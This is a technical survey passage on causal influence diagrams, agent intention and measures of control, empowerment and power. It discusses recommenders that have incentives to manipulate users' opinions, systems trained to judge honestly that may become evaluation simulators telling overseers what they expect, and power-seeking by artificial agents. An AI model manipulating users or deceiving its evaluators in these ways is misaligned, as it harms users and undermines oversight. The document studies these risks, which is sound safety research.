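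The graph is the same whatever the price of watering, but seeing the sky is worth something to the gardener only if watering costs between 0.18 and 0.72. If it costs less than 0.18, he should always water, and if it costs more than 0.72, he should never water. In both cases the sky makes no difference to his decision, so it has neither value of information nor a response incentive. The information is worth most, 0.135, when watering costs 0.45.

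For value of information, completeness was harder to prove than soundness. If d-separation fails, the utility may depend on X, but learning X might never improve the agent's decision. Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which the agent does worse without X.

These results are most useful for ruling incentives out. If no path leads from a system's decision through some variable to its utility, the system has no instrumental control incentive on that variable, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. A designer can sometimes build the system so that no such path exists.

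### A recommender that changes its users' opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the tests to a system that uses a model of a user's original opinions to choose which posts to show them, and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. Because a path leads from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks, the system may have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions. For example, if emotional users are easier to predict, the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

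The proposed repair changes the utility so that the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would make with their original opinions. This deletes the arrow from influenced opinions to utility, which removes the instrumental control incentive. The system still has an incentive to choose posts that the user would like if their opinions hadn't changed.

The repaired utility is a path-specific objective, which counts a decision's effects along some paths and ignores those along others. Carey writes that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to unify a range of proposals for protecting "delicate" parts of a system's surroundings, such as users' preferences or training data. In a toy model, their method reduced the rate at which a recommender changed its users' preferences.

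A commenter on the Alignment Forum gave an example of what the repair does. A system picks five posts to suggest one after another, and the user leaves the site the first time they don't click. The user clicks on a suggested cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but if they do, their opinion of pandas changes and they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts would get about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts would get 0.4 × 5 = 2. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas. The repaired system ignores the change of opinion, so it values the panda posts at only about 0.66 clicks and shows cats.

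The repair removes the system's reason to change the user's opinions but keeps the arrow from the posts to the opinions. The same commenter noted that if every available post changes the user's mind about something, the user's opinions will change whichever posts the system picks. Carey's thesis defines a broader "impact incentive" that covers an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence is useful to the agent or only a side effect.

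Everitt and colleagues stress that the click prediction must also describe the original user, without the effects of earlier posts. They suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post gets when offered individually. The commenter replied that posts are not independent of one another in practice. One could learn from a single post per user, but this would leave much less data and might make the recommendations considerably worse.

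### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the repair can fail even when the diagram looks right. Their example is a mobile game whose matching system earns utility from a player's purchases. The system can match a beginner against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, overrates the weapon and buys it. The repair would reward the system for what the beginner would have bought with their original ranking of the weapons, all else being equal.

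Suppose the expensive weapon is a flashy sword that works exactly like the ordinary longsword. The beginner learns the same thing about how to play whichever sword the opponent carries. The repair works in this case because the beginner would buy the cheaper sword once the original ranking is restored, and the system therefore gains nothing by showing off the flashy one.

Now suppose the expensive weapon is a mace, which is as good as the longsword but requires different skills. Beginners who face a mace learn something about how to use one, and they also come to overrate it. The repaired system has to predict what someone would buy if they had picked up the mace skills but kept their original ranking, and its data contain nobody like that. Two hypotheses fit the data equally well:

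- Purchases depend on the player's ranking of the weapons. The system then predicts that this player would buy the longsword, and the repair works.
- Purchases depend on the player's skills. The system then predicts that this player would buy the mace, and it goes on pushing maces as if nobody had repaired it.

A larger data set might include a few people with mace skills and an unchanged ranking, but they would probably be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of all players on the artist's behaviour.

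In the comments, the designers of the repair agreed that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect even if it has no control incentive on it, especially when the variable is statistically related to the utility. They had renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" for this reason. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The designers conceded that there might be "some interesting subtleties" and did not take the argument further.

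Another commenter suggested adding the player's skills to the diagram and treating them like the ranking. This closes the gap in the example, but other channels may remain, and each one the designer closes makes the system worse at its job. The commenter said that picking opponents at random would be simpler in practice.

The graphical test still correctly gives the incentives of a system whose utility is the one in the diagram, but the objection shows that training on ordinary data may not produce that utility. The repair depends on a counterfactual about a combination of circumstances that rarely or never occurs, and, as we have seen, models that give the same results on all the available data can give different results for such a case. Armstrong and Gorman suggest instead using counterfactuals about a random future event, which is independent of everything the system can do now.

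### What an agent intends

If an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X, its utility depends on its effect on X, but that effect may not be its reason for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in the same models to capture those reasons. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome.

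In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y, in a set of background settings W, if

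E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed in W to the values it has under π],

and no smaller Y or W would do. An agent can have several reasons for one act, and requiring the smallest sets keeps out side effects and lucky coincidences.

The gardener's best policy earns 0.71. If he never watered but the grass was guaranteed to be as wet as it is under that policy, he would earn 0.86, so he intends to wet the grass. He intentionally causes it to be wet only on clear, dry days when the valve works. On a clear day when it rains, the grass would have been wet whatever he did, so he doesn't intentionally cause it to be wet.

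Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. In a particular model, however, an agent can have the incentive without the intention. Suppose watering costs 0.8, so the gardener never waters. He still has an instrumental control incentive on the grass, because on a clear day his expected utility would rise from 0.20 to 0.92 if the grass were as wet as the sprinkler would have made it and he didn't have to pay. But he does not intend the grass to be dry. He leaves the sprinkler off to save money, and if the grass were guaranteed to stay just as dry, watering would be an even worse option.

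The definition also corrects an earlier one by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, under which an agent can intend something it can't influence. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that earns utility when a user watches a video. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching and is the best result for the system. Under the earlier definition, the system intends the user to watch only in those cases, though it has no effect on whether the user falls asleep. Under the new definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the agent's decision is an actual cause of it, at least according to the agent's own model of the world.

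The phrase "own model" matters because intent depends on what the agent believes. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with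 coins in many places did change its behaviour, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin.

The test is less convincing for language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so on a naive reading it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the new sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so it was not a clean intervention. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition for an agent that chooses optimally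 under every intervention and deviates from the alternative only for a strictly higher utility. It is unclear how closely a language model fits that description.

### Where these models fail

The four graphical tests assume that the agent makes one decision, that it chooses optimally, and that the graph is correct.

The first assumption still lets the tests cover supervised learning and many problems in which an agent acts repeatedly, because the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision. We can also turn later decisions into chance nodes by assuming particular policies for them. If several decisions remain, however, an early one can pass information to a later one indirectly. Carey extends the known results on which observations can matter, but finding a complete test for all such graphs is still an open problem.

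The definitions describe what every optimal policy does, but a real system may not be optimal. It may fail to discover that it could benefit from changing its users' opinions, or it may change them by mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that a designer often knows much of the graph already, having chosen what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. The arrows between the system's outputs and people's opinions are harder to establish, and a fixed diagram is poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

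Carey's thesis assesses the approach candidly. He counts its application to the design of safe AI as only a partial success so far, and discusses three limitations:

- **Practicability.** Only a handful of later works have used the incentive concepts in experiments. To build a path-specific objective, one needs either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how people's preferences would develop naturally. Most leading AI systems don't use explicit causal models, and the data may be expensive. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned the causal structure of its environment. Carey replies that real systems are not that general, and that whatever causal knowledge they have may lie scattered across millions of weights.
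- **Strength.** The graph shows whether an incentive can exist, but safety often depends on how strong it is or on exactly how one variable responds to another. Carey therefore recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.
- **Counterfactuals.** The definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives compare what happens in two different worlds, and experiments can't always settle such comparisons. This does no harm when the graph alone rules an incentive out. Measuring an incentive's strength would require further assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

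The third problem does not affect the gardener's numbers because his equations are given. The value of information and the value of control would be easier to estimate in practice, since each compares the best results an agent can achieve in two set-ups that someone could arrange.

### Honest answers about things nobody can check

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes. This is difficult for questions about latent variables, which the developers can't observe. In their first example, a system answers questions about the weather after reading reports that include temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to infer it, but the developers can't check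 its answers about sunshine against the truth. The diagram has no arrow directly from sunshine to the utility node.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. Friedl and colleagues show that in suitable environments the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system, so developers could hope to get honesty by rewarding correct answers. But a system can earn the same reward by giving whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues call this policy an evaluation simulator.

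They prove two main results. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every system that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may produce either an honest system or an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose engineers train a system to judge whether code is correct, and they label every training example correctly. The system could learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineers would say. These predictions differ only when the system is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice.

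The second result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. A method that favoured simpler policies, for instance, might favour one of the two, though not necessarily the honest one. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may well be false for a very advanced system. They suggest that developers look for training methods that draw on more than behaviour, such as using interpretability research (the study of a system's internal workings) to provide feedback on what the system believes.

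## Measuring how much control an agent has over a variable

An agent's control over a variable depends on how much its choices can change that variable's probability distribution. The simplest measure is a difference in probabilities. For example, turning the sprinkler on raises the probability of wet grass by 0.45. For a numerical variable, such as litres of water in the soil, one can take the difference between its means under different choices.

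A difference is easy to read and shows the direction of the effect, but it compares only two settings, and a difference in means can miss a large effect. Suppose one nozzle always delivers 10 litres a day, and another delivers either 0 or 20 with equal probability. Swapping them changes each day's amount but not the mean. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues raise this objection in *Quantifying Causal Influences* (2013) and prefer a measure in bits, which accounts for the whole distribution and every setting.

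Measures in bits start from entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about a variable:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) · log₂ P(y), summed over the values of Y.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain has an entropy of 0. The grass is wet on 68.9% of ordinary days, which gives an entropy of 0.89 bits.

Mutual information is the average fall in the entropy of one variable when we learn the value of another. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y once we know X. In the gardener's record, the mutual information between the sprinkler and the grass is 0.10 bits. Between the sprinkler and the rain it is 0.05 bits, although he has no control over the rain, so mutual information in a record does not measure control.

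Channel capacity comes closer to measuring control. Imagine that the gardener uses the lawn to send messages to a neighbour who sees only the grass. He chooses the sprinkler setting, so the relevant probabilities are those under do(S = s). The capacity is the highest mutual information between the setting and the grass that he can achieve by varying how often he uses each setting. He reaches it, at about 0.21 bits per day, by turning the sprinkler on about 56% of the time. With a good code, he could send one yes-or-no answer about every five days.

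| Sky | Wet if sprinkler off | Wet if sprinkler on | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Clear | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Cloudy | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

He has little control under cloud because rain would probably wet the grass anyway.

Janzing and colleagues also quote a criterion for perfect control from Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2004). X perfectly controls Y in a given situation if X completely determines Y and setting X can produce every value of Y. The sprinkler fails the second condition on a rainy day, because the grass is wet at either setting. It fails the first on a dry day, because the valve might stick. With a reliable valve, the gardener would have perfect control on dry days, and the capacity would be 1 bit.

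### Setting a variable or cutting an arrow

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure called information flow in 2008. One sets X by intervention, using each value as often as it usually occurs, and computes the resulting mutual information between X and Y:

I(X → Y) = Σ P(x) · P(y | do(x)) · log₂ [P(y | do(x)) / Σ P(x′) · P(y | do(x′))],

where the outer sum is over x and y and the inner one over x′. The sprinkler is usually on 30% of the time, so the flow from the sprinkler to the grass is 0.16 bits. Another version of the measure also sets some further variables Z.

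Janzing and colleagues object to both versions. If X is a copy of Z, setting Z fixes X, and the flow from X to Y is zero however strongly X affects Y. If Z is a copy of X instead, setting Z leaves X free to vary, and the flow can be large. The joint distribution may be the same in both cases, so the measured flow depends on how the two causes of Y came to be correlated. The simpler version, which sets only X, can fail when the effect of X depends on another variable, as the exclusive-or example below shows.

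They propose five postulates for the strength of an arrow or a set of arrows:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the diagram without those arrows still satisfies the Markov condition.
- If the whole diagram is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information between X and Y.
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint distribution of those parents.
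- The strength of X → Y is at least the mutual information between X and Y given the other parents of Y.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

Their own measure satisfies all five. It treats an arrow as a wire, cuts the wire, and feeds the loose end with random values of X drawn from its usual distribution. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the new one, which measures in bits how far apart they are. If Z stands for the other parents of Y, the strength is

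Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) · P(x′)].

In their example, elderly people ask for a vaccine more often than others, but it works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving the same number of vaccinations at random, regardless of age or intention. In the garden example, it means watering the lawn on a random 30% of days, regardless of how the gardener set the sprinkler.

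The arrow from the sprinkler to the grass has a strength of 0.40 bits, almost twice the capacity of 0.21 bits. The formula compares days with the same rain, so it counts the sprinkler's full effect on dry days, even though the gardener can't tell in advance which days will be dry.

The measure also depends on what the agent usually does. If the gardener never watered, the arrow would have zero strength, because cutting it would change nothing. Janzing and colleagues accept this, saying that mutual information captures factual influence and capacity captures potential influence. They prefer mutual information partly because sparse data reveal little about settings that people rarely use. That is a good reason when describing a system from records, but a weaker one when an agent is deciding what to do, since the best option may be one it has never tried.

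The strengths of separate arrows also do not add up to the strength of the whole set. Suppose a sender copies a random bit onto three wires, and a receiver takes the majority value. Cutting one wire never changes the result, so each wire into the receiver has zero strength, but together they have a strength of 1 bit. Conversely, if ten receivers each copy the same bit, the ten arrows have a combined strength of 10 bits, although the sender chose only one bit.

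In *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023) base their measure of control on uncertainty. The causal entropy of Y is the average entropy left in Y after somebody sets X, with each setting weighted by how often the modeller specifies it is used. The causal information gain is the ordinary entropy of Y minus its causal entropy.

In one example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the weather and on advertising. The number of people wearing shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, more than advertising's 0.41 bits, because people wear shorts in warm weather. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising, so it correctly ranks advertising above shorts as a way to control sales.

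In the garden, if the gardener decides whether to water by tossing a coin, the gain is 0.25 bits. If he always waters, the gain is 0.61 bits, even though a fixed setting leaves him nothing to choose. If he never waters, the gain is negative, at −0.11 bits, because the grass becomes less predictable than usual. The measure therefore describes how predictable the agent makes the outcome, not how much the agent can vary it.

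Simoes and colleagues prove that the gain can be zero even when X affects Y. Suppose a light is on with probability 0.9 when its switch is up and 0.1 when it is down, and the switch is always up unless someone intervenes. The light's state has an entropy of 0.47 bits before any intervention and after setting the switch either way, so the gain is zero. The capacity from the switch to the light is still 0.53 bits.

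### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv applied channel capacity to agents and called the result empowerment. The input is a sequence of H actions and the output is the state of the world afterwards:

empowerment in state s = max I(actions 0 to H − 1; state at time H | state s now),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. The intervention sets every action in the sequence. With one action the formula gives ordinary capacity, so 0.21 bits is also the gardener's one-step empowerment over the grass.

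In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Take a robot that can stay where it is or move one square in any of four directions. In the middle of a large floor it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three squares, so its empowerment is 1.6 bits.

Empowerment does not depend on how the agent usually acts, because it is a maximum over every way the agent could choose its actions. It has other problems, which concern what the agent observes, how far ahead it looks, and whether the reachable states matter to the agent.

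### One bit or none

These measures give clearly different results for the staircase light, which is on when its two switches are in different positions. We can write the light's state as Y = X xor Z, where the agent sets X and a fair coin sets Z.

The agent has 0 bits of control over Y if it can't see Z and 1 bit if it sees Z first. The table compares the measures when the agent can't see Z and another fair coin usually sets X.

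| Measure | What one intervenes on | Sprinkler and grass | X and Y, with Z unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probabilities | The variable, at two settings | 0.45 | 0 |
| Information flow | The variable, at its usual frequencies | 0.16 bits | 0 bits |
| Arrow strength | The arrow | 0.40 bits | 1 bit |
| Causal information gain | The variable, by tossing a coin | 0.25 bits | 0 bits |
| One-step empowerment | The variable, at the best frequencies | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |

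Janzing and colleagues count the zeros as failures, because deleting the arrow from X to Y would give a false model. This is right for their purpose, which is deciding which arrows a diagram needs. But arrow strength is 1 bit whether or not the agent sees Z, so it doesn't measure how much control the agent has. They acknowledge that the right measure may depend on its purpose.

Measures based on passive prediction can fail even more badly. Transfer entropy, a common measure for time series, is the information X's past gives about Y's present beyond what Y's own past gives. Ay and Polani imagined two series that copy each other at every step. Y's own past then predicts Y perfectly, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero, although X fully determines Y's next value. Janzing and colleagues note that no observer could distinguish this system from one in which the series don't interact. They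 add occasional copying errors so that an observer could tell the two apart. As the errors become rarer, the transfer entropy still tends to zero, while the arrow's strength tends to 1 bit.

### When a robot is in control of an object

A robot arm can move an object only when the object is within reach. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) ask when an agent controls a particular object. They define the agent as in control if the object's next state depends on the agent's action, given the current state of everything in the model.

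They prove that one policy is enough to test this, as long as it gives every action a nonzero probability. If the object's next state is independent of the action under that policy, it is independent under every policy. If there is any dependence, the agent is in control. They therefore let the agent choose actions uniformly at random and measure the mutual information, in bits, between the action and the object's next state.

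Whether an agent has control depends on the situation, regardless of which action the agent takes. An arm beside an object has control of it even while moving away, because a different action would have touched it.

The measure is estimated by training a neural network to predict the object's next state from the present state and the action, then comparing its predictions for 64 random actions. The tests used two simulated environments, one where an agent slides an object by bumping into it and one where an arm picks an object up. The table gives average precision, which reaches 1 when a method ranks every situation with control above every situation without it.

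| Method | Sliding | Picking up |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between action and object | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Whether the simulator reports contact | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Uncertainty about the object's next state | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a transformer network | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The correct answers for the arm came from a rule of thumb about how far it can move in one step, so that column is less certain.

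Seitzer and colleagues also rewarded the arm for being in control of the object. With no other reward, it learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 attempts. When they added this reward to the one for completing a task, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster.

The method assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the world is already divided into objects. It also needs an accurate model of how actions affect objects, and the neural networks sometimes failed to learn one. It measures control only one step ahead, so it misses control that an agent exercises through a chain of objects.

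### How children and adults judge control

High mutual information between actions and outcomes requires the outcomes to vary and the actions to determine them. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are sensitive to both. In their example, a dimmer dial gives more control than an ordinary light switch because it offers many levels of brightness, but it would give less if each turn produced a random level.

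Their first study involved 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched three machines turn stars into other stars. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot.

- One machine always produced the same size of star, whichever slot the star went into.
- One produced a large, medium or small star to match the slot.
- One produced a random size.

The choice of slot gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of control over size on the matching machine and none on the other two. Yiu and colleagues call the first machine "purely controllable", but its output is only predictable, since the choice of slot doesn't change the size.

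When Yiu and colleagues then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked participants to make an extra-small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults picked the new slot on the matching machine, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Participants also applied the pattern to hats of different sizes and light bulbs of different brightness. For example, 48% of children and 69% of adults chose a correct slot for a dim bulb, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

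Finally, participants chose a machine to keep. When the machine was for working "to make new things", 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine. When it was for playing, 59% of adults but only 31% of children chose the matching machine, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work.

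The second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, put controllable and random variation in the same machine. On one machine, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random, and on the other the reverse was true. Participants tried the machines themselves with 18 stars, then had to make an extra-large or extra-bright star using any of eight slots. Between 42% and 46% of children and 63% and 70% of adults chose the correct slot, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Asked which machine they would keep for making things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. For making things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

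These results are good evidence that people recognise and use controllable variation, but weaker evidence that they value control for its own sake, because in most of the tasks participants had to produce a particular result and the matching machine was the best way to do it. Letting children choose a machine to play with comes closer to testing whether they value control itself, and they showed no preference.

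Yiu and colleagues also cite older experiments with infants. In one, three-month-olds with a ribbon tied from one foot to a mobile above the crib learned to kick to make it move. In related studies, infants kept acting even after they had almost stopped looking at the result. They also smiled and cooed when their actions reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred independently of what they did.

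### What is possible, what is believed and what is done

Yiu and colleagues argue that an agent which learns an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment, but whether it does depends on the kind of empowerment. When the gardener learns how his valve works, the capacity from the sprinkler to the grass stays the same, but he may become better at using it. Two papers from 2026 help to separate this capacity from an agent's skill at using it.

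*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential from effective empowerment, following a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy. Potential empowerment is the most information an agent could transmit to the future from its present state. Effective empowerment is the information it transmits with the skills it actually has, where a skill is a policy the agent can select and follow. If both of the gardener's routines end with the sprinkler on, his effective empowerment over the grass is zero, though his potential empowerment is still 0.21 bits. In the paper's example, a hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and one who exercises effective empowerment walks down one of several trails.

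Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use the capacity between an agent's actions and the observations it anticipates, computed from the agent's own model of the world, to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency in a simple maze. That model may be wrong. If the valve has rusted shut without the gardener's knowledge, he still anticipates 0.21 bits of control but has none. If he wrongly believes the valve is stuck, he anticipates no control and may never try to use it. Anticipated empowerment therefore helps to explain what an agent attempts, but it measures the agent's actual control only if the model is accurate.

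Ji and colleagues prove several results about potential empowerment. They replace fixed sequences of actions with skills that respond to events, and look at the state at a random later time.

Their first result connects empowerment to the set of distributions an agent can bring about. The centre of this set is the distribution that minimises the greatest relative entropy from any member of the set to it. That minimised value, a kind of radius, equals the potential empowerment. In the garden example, the centre gives a probability of 0.75 that the grass is wet. The distributions for "on" and "off" are both 0.21 bits away from it, which equals the capacity.

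The second result relates potential empowerment to the number of attempts an agent needs to reach a particular future state, if it restarts from the same state each time. The agent will usually need fewer attempts if it sticks to a suitable skill than if it picks one at random each time. Potential empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of the expected number of attempts, for the best possible set of skills. States such as doorways tend to score highly because different skills lead quickly from there to different regions. In a small grid world where a key opened extra areas, an agent that sought potential empowerment first fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room.

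The third result relates empowerment to reward. Suppose a world has finitely many states, each state receives a random reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and the agent then picks its best skill. Its expected reward is at least about half the mutual information between skills and future states, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This supports an older conjecture that empowerment helps with a wide range of goals, though measuring an agent's power to achieve a wide range of goals requires separate measures.

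### Objections to measuring control in bits

Measuring control in bits does not reflect how much the differences between outcomes matter. A valve that could set soil moisture to any of 1,000 levels would give the gardener about 10 bits of control, even if all the levels lay within a millimetre of water of one another and the grass grew equally well at every level.

Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a continuous world, an agent can have any number of perfectly distinguishable skills that all lead to nearly the same place. Its empowerment has no upper limit, but its choice of skill makes almost no difference under any reward that varies smoothly from place to place. Even with finitely many states, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the agent has almost no ability to adapt to rewards that depend mainly on states it can't control. Their lower bound also doesn't rank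 situations correctly. In one example, a starting point with two sharply separated outcomes has higher empowerment than one with three less distinct outcomes, but the second offers better rewards on average.

A partial answer is to choose the output variable carefully. Seitzer and colleagues, for example, measure control over one object rather than the whole state, and the gardener could measure his control over whether the grass is healthy. But somebody then has to decide which variable matters, so empowerment loses some of its appeal as a measure that needs no goals.

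**Empowerment depends on the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead.** Suppose one room has ten exits to dead ends, and another has two exits, each leading to a hall with 50 further rooms. With a horizon of one step, an agent has 3.3 bits of empowerment in the first room and 1 bit in the second. With a horizon of two steps, it still has 3.3 bits in the first room but has 6.6 in the second. Ji and colleagues found a similar effect in grid worlds with a door between two halves. When the agent looked one step ahead on average, states in the centre of each half scored highly as well as the door, but when it looked 19 steps ahead, the door stood out. No horizon is correct for every purpose, so any claim about empowerment has to include the horizon used.

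**The result depends on the sensors.** If the output is what the agent observes, a poor sensor reduces its measured control. Suppose the gardener judges the grass by a moisture sensor that is wrong on 10% of days. The capacity from the sprinkler to the reading is only 0.11 bits, about half the capacity to the grass itself, even though the sprinkler works just as well. Similarly, a more detailed sensor can raise the measured capacity without changing the lawn. To measure what the agent does to the world, the output should be the state, because capacity at the sensor measures how well the agent can detect its own effects.

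**Assuming a fixed plan understates control.** Under the original definition of empowerment, the agent chooses all its actions in advance (an open-loop plan). The agent in the exclusive-or example then has zero empowerment over Y, even if it sees Z before it sets X. If it can choose a policy that responds to Z, it has one bit of empowerment.

Using policies as the input, as Ji and colleagues do, fixes this, but we then have to specify what the person observing the outcome knows. If the gardener can see the sky, his policies still give probabilities of wet grass between 0.50 and 0.95, so a neighbour who sees only the grass still gets at most 0.21 bits per day. A neighbour who also knows whether the sky is clear or cloudy could get 0.43 bits on clear days and 0.07 on cloudy ones, or 0.25 on average.

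## Measuring power over outcomes an agent might want

Power, unlike empowerment, depends on which outcomes the agent could bring about if it wanted them. The strictest definitions count only outcomes the agent could bring about with certainty, and they require no information about its goals. Looser definitions include outcomes it could bring about with some probability, but most require someone to list the possible goals and assign each a weight.

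### What an agent can guarantee

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes an agent's situation with a table. The rows are the agent's options (a set A), the columns are the possible states of the environment (a set E), and each cell contains the resulting world, drawn from a set W. Formally, a Cartesian frame over W consists of A, E and a function that assigns a world in W to every pair of an option and a state. The frame contains no probabilities, and the agent can freely choose any row.

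| Option | Rain | No rain, valve works | No rain, valve stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | wet | wet | dry |
| Sprinkler off | wet | dry | dry |

An agent can ensure a property if at least one row has the property in every column, and can prevent it if at least one row lacks it in every column. The agent controls the property if it can do both, so this kind of control doesn't come in degrees.

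The gardener can't ensure wet grass, because the valve might stick on a dry day. He can't prevent it either, because it might rain, so he doesn't control whether the grass is wet. Seeing the sky doesn't help, since all three columns are possible under any sky. A perfectly reliable valve would remove the last column and let him ensure wet grass. With a tarpaulin, he could prevent wet grass by covering the lawn and leaving the sprinkler off. With both, he would control whether the grass is wet.

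The framework also defines observation strictly. An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking one when the property holds and the other when it does not. The gardener can observe the sky in this sense, but not whether the grass will be wet this evening. He could not carry out a plan to turn the sprinkler on if the grass will be dry and leave it off if the grass will be wet. On a rainless day with a working valve, turning the sprinkler on would make the grass wet, and leaving it off would keep the grass dry.

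To compare two frames, Garrabrant and colleagues match each option in the first frame with an option in the second, and each environment state in the second with a state in the first, so that matched pairs lead to the same world. In their example, a driver can take a seaside road or a highway. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, and the highway is always worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. Every option in the old frame has a match in the new one, and the value she can guarantee rises from 5 to 6.

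Guarantees are easy to interpret, but they don't depend on how likely each column is. The gardener can't guarantee wet grass if the valve sometimes sticks, whether that happens once a century or every other day. Adding a single column, such as one for a burst water main, can remove a guarantee that held across all the others.

### More lotteries, more power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses probabilities instead. It represents the agent's situation as a decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and the agent can mix strategies by tossing a coin. One situation gives the agent more power than another, by inclusion, if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more.

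Tarsney's theorems require more than two outcomes, but the gardener's two still illustrate the idea. With the sprinkler, he can set the probability of wet grass anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, while without it the probability stays at 0.50. A reliable valve would extend the range to 1.

Seeing the sky doesn't extend this range, but it gives him new lotteries if the outcomes also record whether he watered. As in the water shortage, he can then water on half of all days and get wet grass with probability 0.86 instead of 0.725. Tarsney points out that free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore it. Similarly, with some idealisation, an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same lottery that would have followed its destruction.

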